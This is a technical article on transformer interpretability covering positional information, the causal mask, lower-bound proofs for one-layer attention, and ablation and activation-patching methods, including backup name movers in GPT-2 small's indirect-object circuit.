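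With four cells, two heads can do the task without an MLP layer if each address bit has its own token. If the last bit is 0, the answer is in cell zero or cell two. The first head gives cell zero a high score. It gives the first address bit an even higher score if that bit is 1, but copies nothing from it. It therefore outputs the content of cell zero for address 00 and nothing for address 10. The second head does the same with cell two, except that the first address bit gets the higher score if it is 0. The sum of their outputs is the right answer for both addresses, although neither head's query contains the whole address. If the last bit is 1, the heads use cells one and three in the same way. Each further address bit doubles the number of heads, so this design soon becomes impractical. Showing that no small one-layer model can do the task requires a proof about size.

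Researchers have made a similar mistake with a toy task from Anthropic. Two ordinary heads can do the task perfectly, one that raises the probability of the token it attends to and one that lowers it. The model seemed to be doing something exotic because a head's value appeared to need information that its source token did not hold. A comment on the forum post *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* calls this a cautionary tale about not understanding the algorithm. An access check can mislead in the same way if its first step describes the job incorrectly.

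### When one token gives away another

By the equation above, a component's only information about unreachable tokens is what can be inferred from the reachable ones, which may be a lot. For example, a first-layer key at "Obama" has no access to the previous word, but that word is quite likely to be "Barack". A first-layer head at a second "Barack" could therefore attend to "Obama" and copy it, and on this text it would look just like an induction head.

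Elhage and colleagues found that this is a large part of what one-layer models do. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy significantly, and heads tended to attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. To tell such a head from an induction head, a researcher can test it on random tokens or change only the unreachable token. For example, changing the first "Barack" to "Susan" leaves the first-layer key at "Obama" the same.

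The abstract of *Attention with Markov* describes the same contrast in models trained on artificial sequences where each token depends only on the one before. Models with two or more layers developed induction heads and estimated the probability of each next token from the input sequence. Single-layer models could not do this. At best they learned one fixed table of which token tends to follow which, and they often got stuck predicting overall token frequencies.

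Deep models also go through a stage where such statistics are enough. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced every head in the Pythia language models with an average over a large body of text. The average depends on which tokens are present, but not on what surrounds them in the particular text. Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Around the time induction began, the replacement started to increase the loss. The models could access all earlier tokens from the start, but for a while that context made little difference to their predictions.

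### Position as a hidden input

Some heads attend to the previous token, or to the token six places back, whatever the words are. A list of reachable tokens cannot explain this, because their attention depends on distance. The graph therefore needs a starting node for each position as well as for each token.

Where the position's arrow leads depends on the model. GPT-2 adds a position code to the residual stream, so queries, keys and values can all receive it. Many newer models use rotary codes instead. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Once the code has rotated the query and key, their score becomes

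$$q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j,$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends only on the distance between the two positions. In the graph, the position has an arrow to every query and key but none to the residual stream or the values. A probe that finds no position in the stream therefore doesn't show that a head lacks access to it.

Position alone can produce a sharp attention pattern. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) contains a proof that a rotary head, apart from degenerate cases, attends unevenly even when every input is the same. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads with a favourite distance in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Before the rotation, the queries of such a head point in nearly the same direction for all tokens, and so do its keys. The words then make little difference,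 and the score is approximately a sum of waves in the distance:

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx \sum_{l} A_l \cos\big(\theta_l (i-j) + \varphi_l\big).$$

The frequencies $\theta_l$ come from the rotary position encoding, and the sizes $A_l$ and shifts $\varphi_l$ hardly vary between tokens. The head therefore attends to tokens at the distance where the waves reinforce one another. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues found heads that attended mainly to tokens 0, 1 or 2 positions away, and others that attended mainly to tokens more than 500 positions away. The patterns persisted on random prompts, as expected if the words hardly affect where these heads attend.

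This means the first explanation of copying could still work in some cases. In the sentence about the cat, "sat" is six positions before the second "cat". A first-layer head that always reads from six positions back would copy "sat" and get the right answer without access to the first "cat". Its attention map on this sentence could look the same as an induction head's. Adding a word between "sat" and the second "cat" would distinguish the two heads, since the induction head should still copy "sat" but the fixed-distance head should not.

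### Position from the causal mask

A model can represent position even without a positional encoding. Suppose an attention head gives equal scores to every token it can read, so at position $i$ each token gets a weight of $1/i$. If the first token has a distinctive value, the head writes a third of that value at position 3 and a ninth at position 9, so later components can tell the two positions apart.

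In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained language models with no position codes and found them competitive with standard ones. They could recover positions from inside these models with probes, and conjectured that the models estimate how many earlier tokens each position can read. Such an estimate depends on the causal mask, because without it every position reads the same set of tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that a model with neither mask nor position codes cannot take the order of its input into account.

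The mask only partly replaces position codes, though. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment where the important tokens tended to be at particular places in the sequence. Models with position codes learned to favour either end, while models with only the mask could learn to favour the beginning but not the end.

Ruscio and colleagues found that the mask matters in rotary models too. Rotary scores are designed to depend on distance, not absolute position, but absolute position still helped predict the scores after accounting for distance, mostly at the first few positions in a text. When they removed the mask, this effect fell to between 9 and 35 percent of its original size in three models. They attribute the part that disappeared to the softmax, which divides by a sum with more terms at later positions, and the part that remained to the residual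 stream. This split is rough because removing the mask from a model trained with it changes nearly every vector the model computes. They also describe the effect as occurring in the scores before the softmax, which a head's own softmax cannot alter.

L4H11 in GPT-2 small (head 11 in layer 4, counting both from zero) is the best example of the mask supplying information that seemed to be missing. It attends almost exclusively to the previous token. GPT-2 small has a learned code for each of its 1,024 positions, so the obvious explanation is that the head compares codes. At position 40, for instance, it would attend to the token with the code for position 39.

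Averaging the codes in groups of ten removes the information this explanation needs, since neighbouring positions now mostly have identical codes. But L4H11's attention pattern stays almost the same, and the model still repeats words in the right order. When a prompt asks it to repeat "apple orange", it gives "apple" a probability above 99 percent, and it does equally well with "orange apple".

The missing information seems to come from earlier layers. Some early heads spread their attention fairly evenly over the tokens available to them, and their output changes gradually along the text because the mask lets each position read one more token than the position before it. A few heads in the next layers, such as L2H2, use this change to score later positions higher. They also give a low score to any token that matches the current one. Because the mask hides every position after the current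 one, the previous token ends up with the highest score. L4H11 then appears to combine the rough signals from several such heads into a precise one.

Two interventions support this account. Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's pattern, even with the position codes intact. Averaging the position information in the residual stream just before layer 2, including what earlier heads have added, badly damages L2H2. Doing the same just before L4H11 does little harm, as expected if earlier heads have already identified the previous token. The account also explains why L4H11 does poorly when the same token occurs twice in a row. The early heads avoid attending to tokens that match the current one, which in that case include the previous token.

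It is less certain how much the mask contributes. Codes averaged in groups of ten still give a token's rough position, so the mask may only be needed to distinguish neighbouring tokens.

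## Proofs that a small or shallow network cannot do a task

An access check shows whether information can reach a component, but not how much. In a one-layer transformer, the last position can attend to every earlier token, but information from those tokens reaches it only through the outputs of a few heads. These outputs contain a fixed number of values with limited precision, so they provably can't carry enough information for some tasks.

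Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a small one-layer transformer cannot do induction on long texts, in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their version of the task, the model has to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits for each number does this correctly on every text of $n$ tokens, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. The proof shows that two players could use such a transformer to win a game that can only be won by sending a long message.

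### The INDEX game

Alice has a string of $b$ bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and $b$. Neither knows what the other has. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at his position in her string.

For Bob to be right every time, the message needs at least $b$ bits. Suppose Alice has four bits but sends only three. There are 16 possible strings and eight possible messages, so at least two strings lead to the same message. These strings differ somewhere, say in the third bit. If Bob's number is 3, he gives the same answer for both strings, and it is wrong for one of them.

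The players can turn the game into an induction task by writing a text together. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob writes a question mark in front of the bit he wants and a 0 in front of all the others, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice has 0110 and Bob has the number 3, the text is

0 0 0 1 ? 1 0 0 ?

A model that does the task finds the earlier question mark and outputs the token after it, which is Alice's third bit. The text has $n = 2b + 1$ tokens.

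### Splitting a head's output

Neither player knows the whole text, but together they can still work out what a one-layer model would output. At the last position, a head gives each token a positive number $w_j$, the exponential of its score, and the softmax divides these numbers by their total. If $v_j$ is the value at position $j$, the output is

$$\text{out} = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{N_A + N_B}{Z_A + Z_B},$$

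where $N_A$ and $Z_A$ are the sums over Alice's tokens and $N_B$ and $Z_B$ are the sums over Bob's, including the final question mark.

In a one-layer model, each key and value depends only on its own token and position. The query depends only on the final question mark, which both players know. Alice can therefore compute $N_A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing Bob's number.

For each head, Alice sends Bob her weighted average $N_A/Z_A$, which is a vector of $m$ numbers, and the single number $\log Z_A$. Bob uses $\log Z_A$ to weight her average against his own. For example, if values are single numbers, and Alice's average is 0.8 with $Z_A = 3$ and Bob's is 0.2 with $Z_B = 1$, the head's output is $(3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.2)/4 = 0.65$.

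Bob does this for every head, applies whatever the model does next at the last position, and reads off the output. This is the bit he wants, so Alice's message must have had at least $b$ bits. Sanford and colleagues show that she can round her numbers to a small multiple of $p$ bits without changing the result. Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, put the whole message at no more than $3hmp$ bits, which gives

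$$3hmp \ge b = \frac{n-1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{6}.$$

The proof allows any position codes and an MLP layer of any size, because Bob can run the MLP himself. It assumes that rounding the model's numbers to $p$ bits leaves its behaviour unchanged.

The same argument gives a bound for the toy look-up task, where the address bits have separate tokens. If the last address bit is always 0, the query at the last position never changes. Alice takes the contents of the half of the memory cells that this bit allows, and Bob takes the rest of the address. With $M$ cells, $hmp$ must be at least $M/6$. The one-layer design described earlier also grows in proportion to the memory, because each further address bit doubles the number of heads.

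The argument fails if the whole address is a single token at the end. The query then depends on the address, so Alice cannot compute her weights without knowing it. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do this version with a size that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the memory size. A one-layer transformer can therefore be small for some kinds of look-up, but it must be large if information from several positions has to be combined to determine where a head reads.

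### Why two layers are enough

A first layer can do this combining. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) build the K-composition circuit by hand and run it on the text A C A B D A C D C A. The first layer copies the previous token to each position. At the final A, the second layer then finds the tokens that follow an earlier A, which are C, B and C at positions 2, 4 and 7. A small bonus for later positions breaks the tie, so the model outputs the C at position 7.

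This version gives every token in the vocabulary its own dimension, but a much smaller one is possible. Hampe and colleagues study a closely related task where the text lists pairs of tokens, each a name and its entry, then ends with one of the names, and the model has to output the matching entry. Their two-layer design has one head per layer and only seven dimensions, whatever the size of the vocabulary. It uses two numbers to represent each of $N$ tokens as a point on a circle. The dot product of two points is 1 if the tokens match and at most $1 - 1/N^2$ if they don't. Telling these apart takes a number of bits that grows with $\log N$, so doubling the vocabulary adds only a couple of bits to each number. In a one-layer model, doubling the vocabulary more than doubles the minimum size.

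The INDEX proof doesn't apply to this design because the first layer copies Bob's question mark into the vector at Alice's bit. Alice can then no longer compute her keys alone.

### Longer chains of look-ups

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the approach to several layers by using the causal mask. Their task is a chain of look-ups with the information given in an inconvenient order. For example, a prompt could list the mayor of every town in every year, then the town where each person lives, and then ask who was mayor in 2005 of the town where Anna lives. The model needs Anna's town before it can look up the mayor, but that list comes second, and the year comes only at the end. Because of the mask, no vector in either list can hold the year. The vector at "Anna lives in Leeds" could read the earlier list, but without the year it would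 have to store the mayors of Leeds for every year.

Chen and colleagues proved that a model with $L$ layers cannot do a chain of $L$ such look-ups if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $d$ is the dimension of each head. The number of layers also has to be very small compared with $n$, at most about $\log\log n$. One more layer is enough for a small model to do the task. Without the mask, about $\log L$ layers are enough, because the lists can then read the question and the model can combine neighbouring steps in parallel.

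For two layers, the right-hand side is $n^{1/256}$. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, $Hdp$ is 12,288, so the theorem would apply only to prompts of more than $10^{1000}$ tokens. It shows that depth matters as texts grow without limit, but it does not rule out any task for a model of realistic size.

Given the result by Chen and colleagues, *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) overstates the difficulty for models with a causal mask when it describes an impossibility proof for even two layers as far beyond current techniques. For models without a causal mask, Chen and colleagues explain that such a proof would also settle long-standing questions about the power of simple circuits, which is a good reason to expect it to be hard.

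All these theorems concern a single pass through the model. If a model can write down intermediate answers and read them back, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, one layer is enough for the whole chain, because each answer becomes a new input token and the model uses the same layer again for the next step.

### Counting heads instead of bits

A different kind of proof gives a limit that holds at any width or precision. In two-hop induction, the model applies the induction rule twice. In the sequence B C A B A, the first hop goes from the final A to the B after the earlier A. The second goes from that B to the C after the earlier B, so the output is C.

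Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that $k$ heads in one layer cannot do the task with $k+1$ hops. The proof for one head and two hops uses four texts and is short enough to give here.

| Text | Correct output |
|---|---|
| a 0 b 1 ? a ? | 0 |
| a 0 b 1 ? b ? | 1 |
| a 1 b 0 ? a ? | 1 |
| a 1 b 0 ? b ? | 0 |

The texts differ only in whether they start with "a 0 b 1" or "a 1 b 0" and whether the second-to-last token is a or b. Suppose the model outputs 0 if a certain number is positive and 1 if it is negative. With one head and a linear read-out, this number is a fraction with a positive denominator, so its sign is the sign of the numerator. The numerator is a sum with one term per position, and each term depends only on the token there. The numerator therefore equals $u + v$, where $u$ depends on the start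 of the text and $v$ on the second-to-last token.

The numerators of the first and last texts add up to both possible values of $u$ plus both possible values of $v$, and those of the two middle texts add up to the same total. But the first total must be positive and the second negative, so one head can't get all four texts right. With $k$ heads, the model's decision depends on a sum of $k$ fractions. Once the denominators are multiplied out, every term depends on at most $k$ of the $k+1$ choices in the text, and a similar cancellation leads to a contradiction.

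This theorem applies only to layers that have no MLP, use a linear read-out, and are right on every input. In such a layer, 12 heads cannot do 13 hops, however wide they are. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an MLP can overcome the same obstacle in related tasks by processing counts that the heads collect. So the theorem can rule out a circuit made only of heads in one layer, but not an ordinary transformer layer.

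### GPT-2 small's figures in the one-layer bound

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and a dimension of 768, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ for one such layer is 147,456. The bound is about 170 for a text of 1,023 tokens, the longest odd length the model can read. A one-layer model of this size therefore exceeds the bound by a factor of more than 800. The bound would exclude it only for texts longer than about 885,000 tokens.

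We can make the test stricter. In GPT-2, each head's value has only 64 numbers before the model expands it to 768, so Alice needs to send only about 64 per head. The task can also be harder, like Hampe and colleagues', in which 511 pairs with entries from a vocabulary of 511 tokens contain $511 \times \log_2 511$, or about 4,600, bits.

| One layer with 16-bit numbers | Approximate message limit | 511 single bits | 511 entries (4,600 bits) |
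|---|---|---|---|
| 12 heads, 768 numbers each | 442,000 bits | not excluded | not excluded |
| 12 heads, 64 numbers each | 37,000 bits | not excluded | not excluded |
| 1 head, 64 numbers | 3,100 bits | not excluded | excluded |

As with access, checking a small claimed circuit is more useful than checking the whole model. A count of bits alone would refute a claim that a single first-layer head of this size looks up any of 511 entries without error.

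Failing to exclude a design doesn't show that one exists, but Hampe and colleagues give one for a wide enough layer. Its single head only copies the whole text to the last position, where an MLP looks up the right entry. Each position has its own dimension in the head's output, and the attention weight on a position encodes its token. If the tokens have the numbers 3, 0 and 1 in the vocabulary, the head gives them weights in the ratio 4 to 1 to 2 and outputs the list 4/7, 1/7, 2/7. The MLP can work out the tokens from this list because it also receives the last token.

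For 1,023 tokens, the design needs 1,024 dimensions and probably a very large MLP, so it wouldn't fit into one layer of GPT-2 small. Neither the bound nor this design shows whether another method would fit. Like the copying method described earlier for the toy look-up task, this design doesn't use a head to find the right entry, so its attention map would show no look-up.

### Impossible, unreliable or not learned

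Sanford and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst case. A model that is too small fails on at least one text, but it could be right on nearly all the others.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a version for typical inputs. The prompt lists two functions, such as each person's mother and each woman's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. If each function has $n$ entries and the layer falls short of the necessary $n \log_2 n$ bits by $R$ bits, it answers a random question about random functions wrongly with a probability of at least

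$$\frac{R}{3\,n\log_2 n}.$$

A layer that can carry 90 percent of the bits has an error rate of at least 3.3 percent. The true minimum can't be much higher, because Alice could send 90 percent of the entries in full, and Bob would then fail only when he needed one of the rest. With GPT-2 small's figures, the bound starts to apply at about 11,000 entries per function, far more than fit in the model's 1,024-token context.

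Peng and colleagues also report that chatbots failed at such questions with much smaller functions, and they suspect a common cause. Their theorem doesn't support that suspicion, because it covers only one layer and the chatbots failed on functions far smaller than those it applies to.

Models can also fail at tasks that their architecture allows. Hampe and colleagues trained one-layer models on dictionaries of 100 pairs, with each name and its entry in the same position. Four dimensions are enough for this in theory, but trained four-dimensional models performed at about chance, even when training started from a hand-built design. Models with 16 dimensions were right more than 99 percent of the time. The hand-built four-dimensional design needs extremely sharp attention because its scores for the most similar tokens differ by only 0.00001.

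When names and entries had separate positions, one-layer models did badly even with ten pairs and a vocabulary of 20, answering correctly 14 percent of the time with four dimensions and 22 percent with 32. Hampe and colleagues say this agrees with their theory, but their bound can't explain the failure, because for this vocabulary it requires only $hmp \ge 29$, which a model with 32 dimensions meets even with one bit per number. A model would also score about 22 percent by always naming the most common entry in the list, so these models may not have learned to look anything up.

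The toy look-up model had the opposite problem. With a larger memory, it failed until it was given a third layer, and more width did not help. The blog post *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* attributes this to the larger memory needing a more fully assembled query than two layers can build.

Two layers can build it, though. With four cells, the last position in the first layer can give the first address bit two thirds of its weight and the second bit one third. For the address 10, which is binary for 2, it receives 2/3, the address divided by 3. If $A$ is the address, the second layer can give cell $j$ the score $2Aj - j^2$, which is highest when $j = A$. For address 2, cells zero to three score 0, 3, 4 and 3, and multiplying the scores by a large number makes the attention as sharp as necessary. For a longer address, the weights halve from each bit to the next. The design needs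 more precision as the memory grows, but no more heads or dimensions.

The two-layer model failed to learn a solution that its architecture allows, and the third layer probably made a solution easier to find in training. The post doesn't give the memory size or the accuracy, so it is hard to say how general this is. But the failure of two-layer models in training is not enough to reject a two-layer explanation, since here the same inference would have ruled out a circuit that works.

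## Removing and replacing single components

A component can have access to a piece of information, and enough capacity to carry it, without the model depending on that component. Researchers test for dependence by changing the component's output while the model runs and observing how the prediction changes. The choice of replacement output and the choice of which run to change can each reverse the result.

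### What to put in a component's place

The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Suppose a head's output in some direction is 10 when the answer is "Mary" and 12 when it is "John", and a later layer subtracts 11, which leaves −1 or 1. Replacing the output with its average, 11, leaves 0 and removes only the information about the name. Replacing it with zero leaves −11, which never occurs on real text. If the prediction then fails, the cause may be this unusual value rather than the missing name.

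| Replacement | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including parts that never change | Later components may rely on the unchanging part |
| Value after adding random noise to the input embeddings | Information about the tokens, depending on the amount of noise | The noisy input is unlike any text |
| Mean over a set of texts | Whatever varies between those texts | Perhaps no single text produces the average |
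| Value on a counterfactual input (resampling) | Whatever differs between the two inputs | It brings in information from the other input |
| Constant trained to do the least damage | Whatever varies with the input | Perhaps no text produces the constant |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers means and resampling because both keep the model closer to its usual states. Both also preserve whatever the texts have in common, so a researcher can study how a model picks a name without also disabling its grammar. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the last option in the table, where training starts from the mean and adjusts it to minimize the model's loss.

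The damage from zeros builds up when researchers replace many values at once. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing 71 to 95 percent of a model's connections reduced accuracy to below 0.4 percent in every model with at least 410 million parameters. With means instead of zeros, accuracy was between 14 and 68 percent across the models. With resampling, circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs they came from than on others, but this advantage was not significant with means and disappeared with zeros.

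*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares replacing a component's values with zeros and with means by measuring how far each replacement moves the component from its normal values. The distances differ, and some replacements lie well outside the normal range. Two researchers who both say they "ablated the head" may therefore have done quite different things to the model.

### Breaking a good run and repairing a bad one

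Let $r$ be the reference input, $c$ the counterfactual input, and $Y$ a measure of the behaviour, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Write $Y(r, M(c))$ for the result on $r$ when component $M$ has its output from $c$. Patching can then go in two directions:

$$\text{break}(M) = Y(r) - Y(r, M(c)), \qquad \text{repair}(M) = Y(c, M(r)) - Y(c).$$

*Noising* damages a good run by changing component $M$'s output, so a large effect means that the model needed $M$'s usual output. *Denoising* restores that output in a bad run, and a large effect means that it is enough to bring the behaviour back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore treats noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency.

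The two can disagree completely. Suppose a behaviour involves components A and B, and we score it 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't.

| | Break A | Repair A |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs both A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 1 |

Noising misses components that have a substitute, while denoising misses components that only work together with others. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a head passes on the word "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of the two words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because once its output is restored, the earlier steps no longer matter.

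A successful repair doesn't show that $M$ is the only component that could have produced it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often describe such a component as *the* mechanism, and recommends testing both directions as a partial remedy.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the gap between the two measures:

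$$\text{break}(M) - \text{repair}(M) = Y(r) - Y(r, M(c)) - Y(c, M(r)) + Y(c).$$

The interaction between a component $M$ and the rest of the model measures how much $M$'s effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It is zero if the two effects add up, but in real circuits it can be larger than the effect a researcher set out to measure.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes this circuit and measures the model's performance by the score of the right name minus the score of the other one, which this section calls the margin. Across 100,000 sentences, the average margin was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of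 the time.

"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The paper works backwards from the output, mostly by patching individual paths between heads, and identifies 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Where they work | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Token after the first "John" | Copy "John" to this position |
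| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Do the same by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last token | Read from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last token | Attend to names and lower their scores |
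| Backup name mover | 8 | Last token | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The explanation passes the access check. A name mover's query at the last token must depend on which name appeared twice, and the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry that information there from the second "John". They don't read directly from the first "John", so earlier heads must supply its position.

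Wang and colleagues tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had new names in the same places, the margin fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the repeated name but swapped the places of the first two names, the margin fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. With both the name and the place reversed, it fell to −3.16. These results are good evidence about which information the model uses, because each replacement changed a particular kind of information. The heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, but the position matters more.

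Wang and colleagues ablated components by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three different names. Averages over the original sentences would not have worked as well, because a name occurs twice in every one of them and the averages would still have contained the information that a name was repeated. With everything outside the circuit ablated this way, the 26 heads kept 87 percent of the margin.

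### Why "ablating it changed nothing" does not clear a component

The three name movers have the largest direct effect in favour of the right name, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the margin fell by only 5 percent. They repeated their search in the ablated model, found other heads now doing the copying, and named eight of them backup name movers.

Suppose the margin is 4, with 3 from a main head and 1 from a backup, and the backup supplies 3.5 when the main head is missing. Ablating the main head lowers the margin by 0.5 and ablating the backup lowers it by 1, so the backup looks twice as important. Ablating both lowers it by 4, although the separate effects add up to only 1.5. If an ablation changes nothing, the component may do nothing, something else may have taken over, or the replacement value may still have contained the relevant information.

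Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this in the real circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29 on the paper's sentences, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57. So the backups' reaction protects the behaviour. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

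Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each counterfactual had three different names.

| Head | Group | Break | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 |

L9H9 does more than any other head to repair a bad run, but it ranks only twelfth of 144 when researchers break a good one. L9H6 even looks harmful in the breaking test. L5H5 and L4H11 matter in the breaking test but repair almost nothing, because they depend on a chain of heads and the rest of that chain comes from a sentence without a repeated name. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would miss either the heads that copy the name or the heads that find the repetition.

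The choice of counterfactual also matters. If it only swaps "Mary" and "John", the two directions rank the heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.51 with three different names). They agree more because the swap hides part of the circuit. The repeated name is in the same positions in both inputs, so replacing the output of a head that passes on those positions changes little, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 in the breaking test.

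MLP layers can also compensate for one another, as attention heads do. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. On this task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one early MLP layer lowered the margin by 0.37 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### Holding later heads fixed

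*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) offers a remedy that doesn't require knowing the backups in advance. The idea comes from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives without her throw.

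In the model, the equivalent is to break a run while keeping some later heads at their values from the intact run. If $W$ is the set of later heads that the researchers hold fixed, the effect of $M$ is

$$Y(r) - Y(r, M(c), W(r)).$$

The first term is the ordinary result on the reference input. The second is the result on the same input when $M$'s output is taken from the counterfactual and the heads in $W$ are held fixed. Researchers rarely know which heads to hold fixed, so they draw many sets at random and average the results. In the example with a margin of 4, holding the backup at 1 raises the main head's effect from 0.5 to 3. If half of the draws include the backup, the average effect is 1.75, which is enough to rank the main head first.

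The real circuit shows the same reversal. The backup name movers outranked the main ones by 0.74 to 0.14 when scored alone with all later heads free to change. The main ones led by 1.16 to 0.60 when later heads were held fixed. The two calculations differ only in whether later heads can change, so changes in those heads made the main ones look unimportant.

The corrected figures, though, estimate what the main heads contribute in the intact model, while 0.14 correctly estimates the effect of removing them. Holding heads fixed also creates a state that the model never enters by itself, where earlier heads have failed but later ones produce the same outputs as in the intact model.

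Holding later heads fixed doesn't always lead to better circuits either. *Slaying the Hydra* introduces a method that learns which sets of heads to patch together, and tests it with and without fixed heads. Holding all eligible later heads fixed made the method's circuits worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made them more specific to the task but worse on the two other measures. With one standard setting per model, the method's circuits scored 0.65 for necessity on average, hardly better than the 0.64 from breaking one head at a time. The method's clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes compared with 97.

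### What the backup heads do

Gong and colleagues propose a more direct way to find backups. They measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model, measure it again after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular, not to damage in general.

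The evidence from other cases is weaker. In eight other models, induction heads chosen by this method completed a circuit better than random heads. But they beat a simpler choice, the model's next-strongest induction heads, in only five. The method also requires a researcher to already know the main heads.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers found similar compensation, which they called the Hydra effect, in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model trained without dropout. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, later work traced part of self-repair to layer normalisation, whose rescaling may make the other components count for more when one component's output disappears. This rescaling explains only a small part of the backups' growth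 in the indirect-object circuit, since about 80 percent of that growth remained when Gong and colleagues kept the scaling fixed.

Some apparent repair may not involve any component taking over. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the margin and a later head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the main head also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by 2 rather than 3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the intact model already contains this kind of opposition, and that all seven heads that follow the paper's proposed law in the indirect-object task provide it.

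*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also gives reasons to revise the original account. Wang and colleagues had found that four of the eight backups behave much like name movers. For three of those four, ablation has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they hardly act as backups. L11H2 accounts for more than half of the total change across the eight heads. It lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 when the name movers are gone. If L11H2 had merely stopped opposing the right answer, its effect would have ended up near zero. The change of sign suggests that it takes over some of the work, unless the replacement value pushed it too far.

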